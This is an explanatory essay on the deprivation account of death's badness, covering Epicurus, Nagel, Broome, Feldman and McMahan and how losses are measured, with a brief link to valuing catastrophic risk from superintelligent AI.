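# The deprivation account of why death is bad, and how it bears on valuing catastrophic risk from AI

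## Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us

According to the deprivation account, death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away good life she would otherwise have had. The more good life it takes away, the worse it is for her. Thomas Nagel gave the theory its modern statement in his 1970 essay "Death", and Rebello (2019), in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, says that most philosophers who write on the subject support it. The theory also bears on choices that put a great many lives at stake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how large a risk of universal death would be worth running to get superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and he measures the stakes in years of life for people now alive. That measure is natural if death is bad because of the life it takes away, but odd if death is not bad for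 its victims at all.

Some philosophers since antiquity have held that death is not bad for the person who dies, although most people rank it among the worst things that can happen to them. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) argued that death is nothing to the one who dies and that nobody should fear it. A misfortune normally has a victim who is around to bear it, such as someone in pain, in debt or alone. Death seems to have no such victim, because before a person dies her death has not yet happened to her, and afterwards she no longer exists. Few people believe Epicurus's conclusion on first hearing, but it is hard to say where he went wrong, and different answers lead to different views of how bad a death is.

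### Dying, death and being dead

Epicurus's claim is much more plausible about some of the things we call "death" than about others. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, a defence of Epicurus, distinguishes dying, death and being dead. Dying is the process that leads up to death. It happens while a person is alive, so she can feel it, and it can be long and horrible. Death in the narrow sense is the moment at which she stops being alive, and it may have no duration. Being dead is the condition that follows. Nobody in this debate denies that dying can be bad for someone, and Rosenbaum thinks that most rational people would not much mind the moment of death even if it lasted a fraction of a second and hurt. He thinks they dread the nonexistence afterwards, so he reads Epicurus as making a claim about being dead.

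It is a little puzzling to call being dead a condition, since a person who no longer exists can hardly be in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) addresses this with a suggestion from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg that "Socrates is dead" means, roughly, that Socrates died before now. That can be true even though Socrates no longer exists.

Epicurus and most of his critics assume that death ends a person's existence. The philosopher Fred Feldman named this assumption the termination thesis. He rejects it because he thinks a person can go on existing for a while as a corpse. Rebello answers that survival of this kind is no use to anyone, so death still ends a person's existence in the sense that matters to her interests.

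Belief in an afterlife is a more serious departure, because the argument between Epicurus and the deprivation account assumes that nothing comes after death. Such belief is also common. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) covers it country by country. The median share of adults who believe in life after death was 64%, according to Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries*, with a high of 85% in Indonesia and a low of 38% in Sweden. Brinkerhoff, in *Death, Deprivation and the Afterlife*, points out that these believers have to explain why death is bad if it is not the end. Rosenbaum adds that people who knew they would survive death could not tell from that alone whether death was good, bad or neither.

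### Bad for whom, and in what way

Epicurus's conclusion is only about the person who dies. He can agree that a death may devastate a family or deprive a town of its only doctor. His view also does not imply that killing is permissible. Many critics object that if death is not bad for the victim, a quick and painless killing is hard to condemn. Rebello is sympathetic to the objection but sets it aside, because philosophers disagree about what makes killing wrong. Killing may be wrong because the killer treats a person as a mere means to an end or shows a vicious character, in which case the wrong does not depend on how much the victim loses.

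A person's well-being, or welfare, is made up of what is good or bad for her. Something is intrinsically bad for her if it is bad in itself, as pain is. It is extrinsically bad for her if it is bad because of the difference it makes to other things. Watching a stranger break an arm is not bad in itself for the onlooker, but it is extrinsically bad for her if it upsets her for the rest of the day.

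Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the intrinsic side, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into the three standard families:

- Hedonists hold that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life.
- Desire theorists hold that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out that she got it.
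- Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for her, and that what makes them good is not simply that she enjoys or wants them.

A person's well-being at a given time is positive if the goods she has then outweigh the bads. Her lifetime welfare is how good her whole life is for her, and the easiest way to think of it is as the sum of her well-being over time. Some philosophers doubt that a plain sum is right, because they would prefer a life that starts badly and improves to one that starts well and declines, even if the totals were the same. The deprivation account compares a person's lifetime welfare with what it would have been if she had not died when she did.

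Views differ on which outcomes are better when the number of people is not fixed. On the total view, as *Population Ethics* defines it, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being, whether the extra well-being goes to people who would exist anyway or to people who would not otherwise have existed. A world of 100 people at welfare level 10 is therefore exactly as good as a world of 200 people at level 5. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this idea was that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Writers on AI sometimes use "person-affecting" more narrowly. Bostrom, for example, uses it for a standard that counts only the interests of people who already exist.

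Epicurus's conclusion would be most startling when combined with a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If death is not bad for those who die, and a sudden, painless catastrophe leaves no mourners, it is hard to find anyone for whom the end of humanity would be worse than its survival.

### The argument step by step

Epicurus based his claim that death is the end on a physical theory. He thought the soul consists of very fine atoms spread through the body, which scatter once the body can no longer support life, so sensation stops. He also took pleasure and pain to be the basic guides to what is good and bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005) describes his purpose as largely therapeutic. He regarded the fear of death, and of punishment after it, as the main source of human anxiety, and he blamed that anxiety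 for the endless pursuit of wealth and power.

The argument itself takes up only a few lines. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, tells his correspondent that good and evil require awareness, that death takes all awareness away, and that "when death is come, we are not". Anyone who wants to test this has to supply the missing steps. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death, which its author admits is partly speculative, runs as follows in slightly simplified form:

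1. Pleasant experiences are the only things intrinsically good for a person, and painful experiences are the only things intrinsically bad for her.
2. So nothing is intrinsically good or bad for her unless it is an experience.
3. Her death is not an experience.
4. So her death is not intrinsically good or bad for her.
5. A thing is extrinsically good or bad for her only if it makes her have something else that is intrinsically good or bad for her.
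6. Her death does not make her have any experiences.
7. So her death is not extrinsically good or bad for her.
8. Whatever is good or bad for her is so either intrinsically or extrinsically.
9. So her death is neither good nor bad for her.

In the entry, premise 1 is called intrinsic hedonism and premise 5 is called extrinsic instrumentalism. Premise 3 rests on the difference between an experience and the thing experienced. A person can experience a run in the park, but the run is not itself an experience, because experiences are in the mind and the run is in the park. In the same way, a death is not an experience, even if someone is aware of it coming. Premise 6 relies on the termination thesis. If a person and her death never coincide, her death cannot give her any sensations.

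The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to find a false premise. If "death" means dying, premise 6 is plainly false of anyone who dies in pain, since dying gives her terrible experiences. The argument is therefore strongest if "death" means being dead. But the other premises still imply that dying is bad for a person only so far as it hurts or distresses her. It is hard to accept this, or the further implication that a healthy twenty-year-old who dies in her sleep without feeling anything has suffered no misfortune.

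Epicurus also wanted to show that the fear of death is irrational, so he added that whatever does not trouble us when it is present can cause only groundless pain when we expect it. Someone could accept the nine steps above and still reject this one. He did not think life worthless, and he mocked people who say that it is best never to have been born, asking why they do not leave life if they mean it. But he also thought that a wise person looks for the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as a sensible eater chooses the most pleasant meal and not merely the biggest. His Roman follower Lucretius later reinforced the case by comparing the time after death with the time before birth.

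Rosenbaum's version of the argument is shorter and does not assume hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. He claims that a state of affairs is bad for a person only if she can experience it at some time. To experience something, she must at least be causally affected by it, and since effects come after causes, only things that begin before she dies can affect her. Her being dead does not begin before she dies, so she cannot experience it, and it is not bad for her. On this version, a person does not have to notice something for it to be bad for her. Low-level radiation can harm someone who is unaware of it, because it still affects her.

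### The two premises a critic can reject

The first weak point is step 2, the claim that only experiences are good or bad for us. To reject it, a critic has to say that something can be good or bad for a person without making any difference to how her life feels from the inside. Rejecting hedonism is not enough, because some philosophers deny that pleasure is the only good but still hold that everything good for a person must be some state of consciousness. Their view is consistent with step 2, and the rest of the argument requires only that step.

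On a desire theory, a mother who wants her child to be happy benefits if the child is happy, even if the child has moved so far away that they can never be in contact again. By the same reasoning, a death could be bad for someone by thwarting her desires, without her experiencing anything. The best-known support for the view that well-being depends on more than experience is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences she liked for the rest of her life while she falsely believed them real. Nozick thought it would be a serious mistake to plug in. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they are absorbed in the activity than when they are consciously chasing pleasure. It would therefore be no surprise if people came to value such activities for their own sake, even if pleasure were all that made them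 good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run-through of this one thought experiment. A critic of Epicurus who relies on it is relying on a disputed argument in a large and unsettled debate.

Extrinsic instrumentalism is easier to challenge. On this view, a thing can be extrinsically bad for a person only by bringing her something bad. Nagel replies to Epicurus that a thing can also be bad for her by keeping good things from her. The *Letter to Menoeceus* doesn't defend the narrower view, and it is unclear whether Epicurus had considered the alternative.

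Rosenbaum defends his first premise with the case of a deaf person at a dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony. He argues that the performance cannot be bad for her because she cannot hear it. That seems right, but the example is a poor one for his purpose. If the orchestra had played superbly, she would have missed that too, and most people would say that missing it was a pity for her. Death is much more like missing the superb performance than missing the dreadful one, since people worry about the good they will not be there to have.

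A critic can reject extrinsic instrumentalism without rejecting hedonism. She can agree with Epicurus that only pleasure is good in itself and that the dead feel nothing, and still hold that death is bad for a person because it deprives them of pleasure they would otherwise have had.

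## Nagel's answer: death as the loss of a possible good

Nagel could have answered Epicurus this way without disputing hedonism, but he spent much of "Death", his eight-page essay in the journal *Noûs*, attacking the idea that only a person's experiences can be good or bad for her. He sets immortality aside and begins with a disagreement. Some people think that life is all anyone has, so losing it is the greatest loss a person can suffer, while others make Epicurus's point that nobody is left to bear the loss. Nagel sides with the first group, though he hedges his conclusion.

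Nagel revised the essay for his 1979 collection *Mortal Questions*, and several well-known passages, including one where he expresses a doubt about his own theory, appear only in the later version.

### Why being dead is not what is bad

Nagel thinks that if death is an evil at all, it can only be because of what it takes away. We value being alive, doing certain things and having certain experiences. Some of these goods, such as perception, desire, activity and thought, are so general that they make up human life. Most people consider them great benefits, even though they make misery possible as well as happiness.

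In the revised essay, Nagel goes further and says that if we set aside everything in a person's experience that makes her life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". On this view, a life can be worth living even if its bad experiences outweigh the good ones. The deprivation account does not depend on this claim. Someone who thinks that bare experience has no value can still say that death is bad when it takes away a happy future, though she will count fewer deaths as bad than Nagel does.

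Nagel makes two further observations about the value of life. First, it does not attach to the mere survival of the body, since almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. Second, more of this good is better than less, and Bach had more of it than Schubert simply because he lived longer.

The evil of being dead does not accumulate over time in the same way. Shakespeare died three centuries before Proust, but nobody thinks he has therefore suffered more of it. Nagel also considers someone who is frozen for three hundred years and then revived. If the technique worked, she would notice only a sharp break in her experience. She might find her friends dead and the language changed, which Nagel admits in the revised essay are real drawbacks. But if she lost none of her conscious life, it would be out of place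 to pity her for the three centuries themselves. Strictly, this is a case of unconsciousness, since a frozen person arguably still exists. For nonexistence, Nagel relies on the time before we were born, which few people regard as a misfortune.

The same examples count against a popular explanation of the fear of death, that people try to imagine what it is like to be dead, fail, and conclude that death must be mysterious and terrible. Nagel points out that being totally unconscious is just as impossible to imagine from the inside, yet people who dread death do not usually dread a dreamless sleep.

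So Nagel arrives at the deprivation account, on which death is bad because life is good and death removes it. The account does not imply that every death is bad. Nagel allows that particular evils may outweigh the general goods of being alive, and someone whose remaining life would have been bad enough is fortunate to miss it.

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, objects to the way Nagel contrasts the good of life with the evil of death. On Broome's view, to say that life is good is just to say that it is better than death, and to say that death is bad is to say that it is worse than life. What people do and experience while they are alive explains both. Broome admits that this is in effect what Nagel says, but complains that Nagel presents a trivial truth as if it were a puzzle. Broome seems right about what makes death bad, but the good of life and the evil of death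 still differ in timing. We can say when Bach enjoyed his extra years, but it is hard to say when Schubert suffered the lack of them, and Broome agrees that this is a real problem.

### Harms that nobody feels

Nagel answers the claim that nothing can be bad for a person unless she minds it by pointing to what it would imply. Under that claim, if a man's friends betrayed him, laughed at him behind his back and despised him while treating him politely to his face, this would be no misfortune for him as long as he never found out and never suffered for it. It would not harm him if the executor of his will ignored his wishes, or if people came to believe after his death that his brother had written all his books. Nor could we say that a man was unfortunate to spend his life cheerfully trying to communicate with asparagus plants.

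An Epicurean can reply that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it. In the revised essay, Nagel says the natural view is the reverse, that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. It surely seems that way to the person who finds out. But a hedonist can answer, as she does about the experience machine, that people came to value loyalty for its own sake because disloyalty so often leads to pain.

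The betrayal case also differs from death because the betrayed man could still find out. Rosenbaum requires only that a person be able to experience a bad thing at some time, so he can agree that the betrayal is bad for the man. The examples of the executor and the brother in Mexico are closer to what Nagel needs, because their victim is dead and can never find out, but an Epicurean is also most likely to reject them.

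Nagel's main example is meant to come as close to death as possible. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has, so he is free from care. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune, chiefly for the man himself. But everything that Epicurus's followers say about death seems to apply here too. The man does not mind his condition, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. The intelligent adult seems to have disappeared, and the creature left behind needs only "a full stomach and a dry diaper" to be happy.

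According to Nagel, the puzzle arises because we look only at the man as he is now. A contented infant is not unfortunate. The victim is the adult, and to see what has happened to him we have to consider who he was and who he could have been by now. More generally, Nagel suggests that good and bad fortune belong to a person with a history and possibilities, and that we often cannot tell how someone is faring from her state at a single moment. Damage and deterioration are obvious examples, since a thing has deteriorated only if it was once better. Nagel thinks that whether a person's hopes and possibilities are realised matters to her good as much as her capacity to suffer and enjoy does.

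He then says that what happens to a person can include events outside the boundaries of her life. Breaking a promise made to a dying man, for instance, injures him after he is dead. The person who suffers a misfortune must have existed at some time and place, but the misfortune need not have a definite date. To show that this is not unusual, the revised essay gives the example that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV. The two men never lived at the same time, and it would be odd to ask when the statement was true.

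The brain injury case has a weakness, which Nagel half admits when he says there is some doubt whether the intelligent adult still exists. If he does not, the injury is very nearly a death, and a determined Epicurean will treat it as she treats death. If he does, the misfortune has a living victim, unlike death. The example therefore does not refute Epicurus by itself, but it makes his position much harder to hold, because anyone who says the dead lose nothing must either explain why the injured man has lost something or deny that he has.

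Broome thinks Nagel was unwise to rest his case on such examples, because a hedonist will deny that unfelt ridicule is bad for anyone. He offers a less contentious case. Someone wins a lottery, but because of a computer glitch she never hears about it or receives the prize. If the prize would have given her pleasure, the glitch was bad for her, even if pleasure is the only good and even though she never feels any worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death makes a similar point with a sedative. Sedating a patient before surgery is good for her because it prevents pain, but sedating her before a joyful occasion is bad for her because she misses the joy.

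Broome's argument is the better reply to the claim that all good and evil lies in sensation, because it doesn't have to dispute that claim. But Epicurus also argued that death never coincides with its victim. Broome finds this second argument more persuasive and says Nagel did not properly deal with it. The lottery example doesn't address it either, because the winner is alive while she misses her prize. The man with the brain injury comes closer, since his continued existence is in doubt.

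### Keats, Tolstoy and the normal span of life

Even if missing a good can be a misfortune, it is hard to believe that it always is. Someone who is not a genius, or not rich, misses much that she would have enjoyed, but it sounds strange to say that this harms her. Nagel recognizes that a good must have been sufficiently possible for its loss to count as a misfortune, and he calls this the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil.

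Nagel compares the death of Keats at 24 (he was in fact 25) with that of Tolstoy at 82. Most people regard Keats's death as tragic but not Tolstoy's. Both men will be dead forever, so the difference cannot be how long they are dead. Keats's loss was greater in the sense that he missed many years of life that Tolstoy had. But Nagel warns against concluding that Tolstoy's loss was small. It may be worse to die at 24 than at 82 and still be terrible to die at 82, "or even at 806".

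Nagel argues that mortality can be a misfortune even though it is a normal limit for our species. He grants that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and that it would not be one for us if human beings were naturally blind. But living makes us familiar with the goods that death takes away, whereas a mole cannot appreciate sight. Seen from outside, human beings have a natural lifespan of not much more than a hundred years, but a person does not experience her own life as having such a limit. Death cancels a future that seems open-ended to her and that would contain the same mixture of good and bad she has put up with so far.

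Nagel concludes that whether a death is normal seems to have nothing to do with how bad it is. The revised essay adds, by analogy, that if everyone were bound to die after six months of physical agony, the agony would be no less unpleasant for being inevitable. If people normally lived for a thousand years, everyone would think it a tragedy to die at 80. Nagel suggests that dying at 80 may be a tragedy now too, only a more widespread one.

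The analogy with agony shows that a bad thing is still bad when it is inevitable. It is less helpful for deciding whether dying at 80 is bad in the first place. Agony is bad whatever we compare it with, but missing out on something is bad only compared with an alternative, so we still need to know which alternatives count. The philosopher Kai Draper suggests, as reported in the Stanford entry, that missing a good is harmless when getting it was highly improbable. If that is right, Tolstoy did not suffer a misfortune by failing to reach 806, though he may have suffered one by failing to reach 85.

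Broome thinks the question "Is it terrible to die at 82?" is almost empty. Dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, and he thinks that once we have made all such comparisons there is nothing more to find out. This seems adequate for someone choosing between options, such as a doctor deciding on a treatment, who needs to know only which outcome is better and by how much. It will probably not satisfy someone who wants to know how to feel about being mortal, which is much of what Nagel was asking. Nagel himself ends cautiously, writing that if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, then "it may be that a bad end ...".

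### Nagel's doubt about his own account

Lucretius argued that we should not mind being dead, since we do not mind the time before we were born. Nagel replies that a person who dies would otherwise have gone on living, but that she could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. So death deprives her of time in a way that her birth does not. In a footnote to the revised essay, he says this argument troubles him because it seems too sophisticated to explain such a simple difference in how people feel about the two periods.

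He takes an example from Robert Nozick to show why. Suppose people develop from individual spores that existed indefinitely long before their birth. In nature, a spore never hatches more than a hundred years before its permanent end. Then someone finds a way to make spores hatch early, and the people born from them have thousands of years of active life ahead. A person who hatched at the usual time could now imagine having been born thousands of years sooner. Nagel sets aside whether that would really have been the same person. If it would have been, she has lost thousands of years of possible life by being born too late.

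On the deprivation account, that could be a far greater loss than an ordinary death at 40. Nagel thinks she would have reason to regret it, but that her regret would differ from the feeling many people have about death. He concludes that an analysis in terms of lost possibilities leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness, and that Lucretius's argument still needs an answer.

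This is a large concession, since it means that deprivation may be only part of what is bad about death. But the concession depends on assuming that our feelings show how bad the two losses are. People also feel differently about past and future pain, and few would conclude that an hour of agony did less harm to its victim because it is over. Nagel mentions pain himself, and suspects that a proper answer would need a general theory of why we treat the past and future of our own lives differently. He credits Derek Parfit's work, then unpublished, with showing him how hard that would be.

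### From an essay to a theory

Nagel gives no method for working out how bad a particular death is. Other philosophers supplied one by stating the comparison more exactly. Fred Feldman did so in 1991 using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The value of a world for a person is everything good for her in it minus everything bad for her in it, as Bergström (2014) explains in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*. Feldman measures how bad an event is for her by comparing the value for her of the nearest world in which it happens with that of the nearest world in which it does not.

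Broome reaches much the same result by comparing whole lives. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), he says the harm of dying now is the difference between how good a person's life will be overall if she goes on living and how good it will be if she dies. He treats this as equal to the benefit of staying alive, and he wants to use it in practical decisions, such as whether to risk going hang-gliding or how much a government should invest in health.

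The philosopher Ben Bradley shows that a strict hedonist can hold the deprivation account. In *Well-being and Death* (2009), he argues that pleasure is what makes a life go well and that death is generally bad because it deprives its victim of more of a good life. He also claims that death is bad for the victim after it happens, at the times when she would have been living well. Luper (2009), in a review of the book, rejects that last claim and says that most theorists do too. But he reports that nearly everyone now agrees that death harms people by depriving them of goods, though they disagree about which goods matter.

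In another paper, *How Bad Is Death?*, Bradley points out that, on this account, how bad a death is need not depend on how good the person's life was before it. Nagel's essay does not discuss this consequence. If two women die at 40 and each would otherwise have had the same forty good years, their deaths are equally bad for them, even if one had been happy since childhood and the other had only just begun to enjoy her life.

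## How the loss is measured, and against which future

The deaths of Bradley's two women are equally bad because the gap between the life each had and the life she would have had is the same. The simplest way to measure that gap is to subtract:

*badness of a death = the person's lifetime welfare if she had not died then − her actual lifetime welfare*

The death was bad for her if the result is positive and good for her if it is negative. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, calls this the life comparative account. The same subtraction works for other events, and Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it as a general account of harm. A visit to the dentist can therefore be good for a patient even though the drilling hurts, because her tooth would have ached for months without the visit.

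According to McMahan, Fred Feldman likes this method because it doesn't require comparing being alive with not existing. It takes the difference in value between a shorter life and a longer one, so nobody has to say how well off the dead are.

### Hilda's two futures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have flourished for 25 years and then suffered for her last five, dying at 25 is bad for her, because the good years would have far outweighed the bad. If those 25 years would have been miserable and only the last five good, dying at 25 is good for her.

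The entry gives no figures, so these are invented to make the arithmetic easier to follow. A year in which good and bad exactly balance scores zero, and each of Hilda's first 25 years scores 6 points.

| | Good years, then bad | Bad years, then good |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 25 | 25 × 6 = 150 | 25 × 6 = 150 |
| 25 to 50 | 25 × 8 = 200 | 25 × −3 = −75 |
| 50 to 55 | 5 × −4 = −20 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Lifetime welfare if she lives to 55 | 330 | 100 |
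| Lifetime welfare if she dies at 25 | 150 | 150 |
| Badness of dying at 25 | 180 | −50 |

Hilda's first 25 years add 150 points to both the longer and the shorter life, so their value doesn't affect the bottom row. The date of her death does matter. In the second future, dying at 25 spares her a net 50 points of misery, but dying at 50 would deprive her of later good years worth 25 points.

Welfare does not really come in points, and Feldman would not simply add them up if it did, because he thinks a good's contribution to a life depends partly on whether the person deserves it. It is also hard to know what anyone's future would have held. If a man dies of cancer at twenty, we cannot say whether he would have had children. McMahan considers counting lost opportunities instead of lost goods, since the man at least lost the chance to become a father. This helps only a little, because we do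 not know exactly what opportunities he would have had either. We can still make a reasonable guess from how similar lives tend to go, then reduce our estimate of the loss to allow for our uncertainty.

### What "if she had not died" means

Even if we knew everything about how people's lives would go in various circumstances, we would still have to decide which circumstances to consider. Rebello remarks that claims about what would have happened are notoriously vague, and "if she had not died" is especially vague because there are so many ways of not dying.

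"If she had not died" might mean "if she had never died at all". But if nothing else about the world changed, a person who never died would keep ageing until she was like the struldbrugs in Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, who live forever without health or memory, and any death would be better than that. We could instead imagine a healthy immortality, and Nagel seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote that death cancels an open-ended future. In his 1988 article *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan objects that we can imagine dreadful futures as easily as delightful ones, so being able to imagine a future does not make it the right one to compare with. When we ask how bad someone's death was, we usually want to know how much worse it was than living somewhat longer and dying of something else.

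Feldman's nearest-world test comes from a standard theory of "if" statements associated with the philosopher David Lewis. To find out what would have happened if nobody had struck a match, we consider what happens in a world where nobody strikes it but which is otherwise as much like ours as possible.

Applied strictly, the test implies that almost every death is a trivial loss. Bergström objects that the nearest world in which someone does not die at a certain moment is presumably one in which she dies a second earlier or later, and that world usually differs negligibly in value from the actual one. Feldman could answer that we should imagine that the cause of death was absent, not just that the timing was different. But there are many ways to imagine a cause being absent, and the one that changes the least is often the wrong one to use.

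In one of McMahan's cases, a man lost in thought steps off the kerb in front of a bus and dies instantly. If his step had been a little shorter, the bus would have struck him a glancing blow and left him with permanent brain damage and painful disabilities. A shorter step is at least as small a change as his looking up and staying on the pavement. If the disabled life would have been bad enough, the nearest-world test could imply that his death was a lucky escape. We don't think of it that way, even after hearing about the shorter step. We compare his death with the life he would have had if the bus had missed him.

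### McMahan's two proposals

In 1988 McMahan tried to fix the test by removing more of what led up to the death. His example is a young cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade, shot dead by a Russian soldier named Ivan. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer a few seconds later. The nearest world without the fatal shot may well be one in which Boris kills him instead, so the officer seems to have lost only a few seconds of life.

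The remedy is to imagine away the entire chain of causes that led to the death, while keeping the laws of nature the same, and ask what would have happened instead. McMahan calls this chain the death's transitive cause. Without the chain that brought the officer under Ivan's fire, there would presumably have been no Crimean War, and so no threat from Boris. The officer would have lived for many more years, so his death counts as the loss of those years.

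It is hard to say where the chain begins. By definition it includes the cause of every cause in it, so it contains the war, whatever caused the war, and so on back to a time before the officer was born. If we took all that away, he might never have existed. McMahan limits the chain by leaving out background conditions, such as Ivan's birth and the oxygen Ivan breathed, but he admits he has no analysis of the difference between a cause and a condition.

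He also describes a woman, Genette, who dies of an incurable genetic condition and could not have existed without it, so we cannot measure her loss by imagining that she never had the condition. We could accept that her death was no misfortune, since she had the longest life she could have had. We could ask how the person most like her but without the condition would have fared. Or we could suppose that her condition never took effect, even if that would break a law of nature. McMahan finds all three answers plausible and does not choose between them.

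By 2002 McMahan had stopped looking for a rule that everyone would be irrational to reject. He tried instead to describe how people actually choose a comparison. They tend to pick the best future that was open to the person, with the cause of death and its effects completely absent, and they leave her past as it was. They also want the alternative to be realistic, so they do not compare a pedestrian's death with a future in which friendly aliens beamed her to safety.

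These preferences can conflict. Someone may die of a disease that has slowly disabled her for decades. To imagine that she never had the disease, we would have to rewrite most of her life. McMahan thinks we usually keep her past and compare her death with living on disabled. Comparing her actual life with one in which she was never ill would measure how bad it was for her to have the disease, not how bad it was to die. He says that how we settle such conflicts seems "more a matter of psychology than of rationality". So the life comparative account does not by itself assign a definite badness to each death, because someone first has to choose the comparison.

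For some deaths, more than one comparison is reasonable. McMahan's example is Mort, who dies at thirty of a haemorrhage brought on by cancer. Without the haemorrhage he would have lived a few more days in agony, and without the cancer he would have lived for decades. His family can reasonably feel both relieved and heartbroken. In 1988 McMahan was dissatisfied with having several verdicts and wanted a single one that did not depend on context. In his later book he accepts that there may never be a uniquely correct evaluation, which brings him close to Broome's view that the comparisons are all there is to know. But he still thinks that most deaths resemble the pedestrian's, where one comparison stands out.

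A doctor treating Mort would have an easier task than a philosopher judging his death afterwards, because only the futures she can bring about matter to her decision. She should compare his death with a few painful days if all she can do is prevent the haemorrhage, but with several years of remission if a new treatment could give him those.

### Deaths that would have come soon anyway

A different problem arises when something else would soon have killed the person anyway. Suppose the man who steps in front of the bus is twenty, and an autopsy finds an aneurysm, a weak spot in a blood vessel in his brain, that would have burst and killed him within a week. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. If the bus had missed him, he would still have had the aneurysm, so at 8 points per year of life, the bus deprived him of about 0.15 points. With neither the bus nor the aneurysm, he would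 have lived another forty years, worth 320 points. McMahan points out that nobody could comfort the man's mother by telling her that her son had lost only a week.

The small figure does seem right, however, for deciding whom to rescue. In an earlier pair of cases from McMahan, a bus kills two men of about thirty, Joe and Schmoe. Schmoe was healthy, but Joe had a hidden disease that would have killed him within two months. If a bystander who knew this could have pulled only one of them out of the way, it would have been better to save Schmoe, other things being equal, because he had more to lose. But the small figure seems badly wrong as a measure of what Joe's mother has to grieve over.

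Feldman answers, in the case of the cavalry officer, that the tragedy was that he died young, not that he died at that moment or from that bullet, so we should look at the nearest world in which he does not die young. McMahan replies that this changes the subject from the officer's actual death to any death in youth. It also seems arbitrary to stop at youth, since we could equally ask what would have happened if the officer had not died before old age, or had not died at all.

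McMahan also tries a more systematic approach. Suppose that without the aneurysm the twenty-year-old would have lived until a heart attack at 60, and that without the heart attack he would have lived until a stroke at 80. Dying of the aneurysm would have deprived him of forty years. Being killed by the bus a week earlier can hardly be less bad, so it must have deprived him of those forty years too. By the same reasoning, it also deprived him of the twenty years between the heart attack and the stroke, and of whatever years he would have had after 80 without the stroke.

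But this reasoning has no obvious stopping place. If we stop at a normal lifespan, an energetic old woman full of plans loses nothing when a bus kills her at 95. We could stop instead at about 122, the longest reliably recorded lifespan. But if a scientist discovered how to extend human life beyond its present maximum, and lightning killed him before he could tell anyone, that would seem to be a misfortune for the rest of us, even for those who reach the present maximum. If we never stop, and we let ageing take its normal course, the future we compare death with is again that of the struldbrugs.

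So McMahan returns to the simple comparison and accepts that the young man's death, taken alone, deprived him of a week. He adds that the young man also suffered a much larger overall loss, of at least forty years, because the bus killed him and the aneurysm would have killed him if the bus had not. The autopsy changes what we should blame for this loss, but not its size. The same distinction works in Joe's case. The bystander can go by what each man would lose if the bus killed him, while Joe's mother grieves for everything her son might have had.

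An overall loss can be difficult to divide between its causes. McMahan imagines a man of twenty whose brain is severely damaged in an accident, and who dies in an earthquake a week later. Suppose that a healthy year would have been worth 8 points to him and a year with the damage 1 point, and that he would have lived another forty years if not for the earthquake. Since the earthquake was coming anyway, the accident deprived him only of the difference between a healthy week and a week with the damage, about 0.13 of a point. The earthquake then took forty years of life with the damage, worth 40 points. But he lost about 320 points in all, and neither event accounts for the remaining 280 or so. McMahan admits he is uncertain what to say about this, although anyone deciding how much to blame or punish a person for one of the two events might need to know. The same difficulty would arise if one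 catastrophe wiped out humanity shortly before another would have done so.

The philosopher Matthew Hanser would attribute the whole loss to whatever actually caused the death. If a murderer kills someone moments before a Mafia gang would have done it, the gang has caused nothing, so Hanser thinks the murderer must have taken the victim's whole future. McMahan suspects we are inclined to agree because the murder is so wrong. He thinks killing can be seriously wrong even when it deprives the victim of only a few minutes of life.

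Measuring death by overall losses also risks implying that everyone is equally unfortunate. Gerry, another of McMahan's characters, dies of a heart attack at the biological limit of human life. He too would have had an indefinitely long future if not for ageing, disease and injury. McMahan accepts that Gerry is unfortunate, but says there is less reason to grieve for him than for Joe because Gerry has already had a fair share of life.

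The deprivation account does not support the common view, which Bradley notes, that a death is less bad if the person had lived well or accomplished great things. His example of the two women shows this. Gerry's long life may be a good reason to call him lucky on the whole, but it does not make another year worth any less to him.

### Missing what was never likely

Nagel's worry about people who are not geniuses applies to any account that counts as a harm whatever leaves us worse off than we might have been. Few people feel harmed by not being geniuses, or by not living in good health for a thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this "harmless preclusion", and an Epicurean can argue that death is harmless in the same way.

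Nagel's limit on how possible a good must be and Draper's appeal to probability would each explain why we do not mourn the thousand years. But McMahan describes a patient who dies at twenty of a congenital disease that nobody has survived past that age. His death at twenty was certain, yet it seems as tragic as that of a healthy twenty-year-old killed by a bus. McMahan suggests comparing it with a life in which doctors had found a cure. No cure was available, but people do sometimes find cures for diseases that had none, whereas aliens never rescue anyone. That seems a fair description of how we think, though it makes the futures we count depend on what we are used to.

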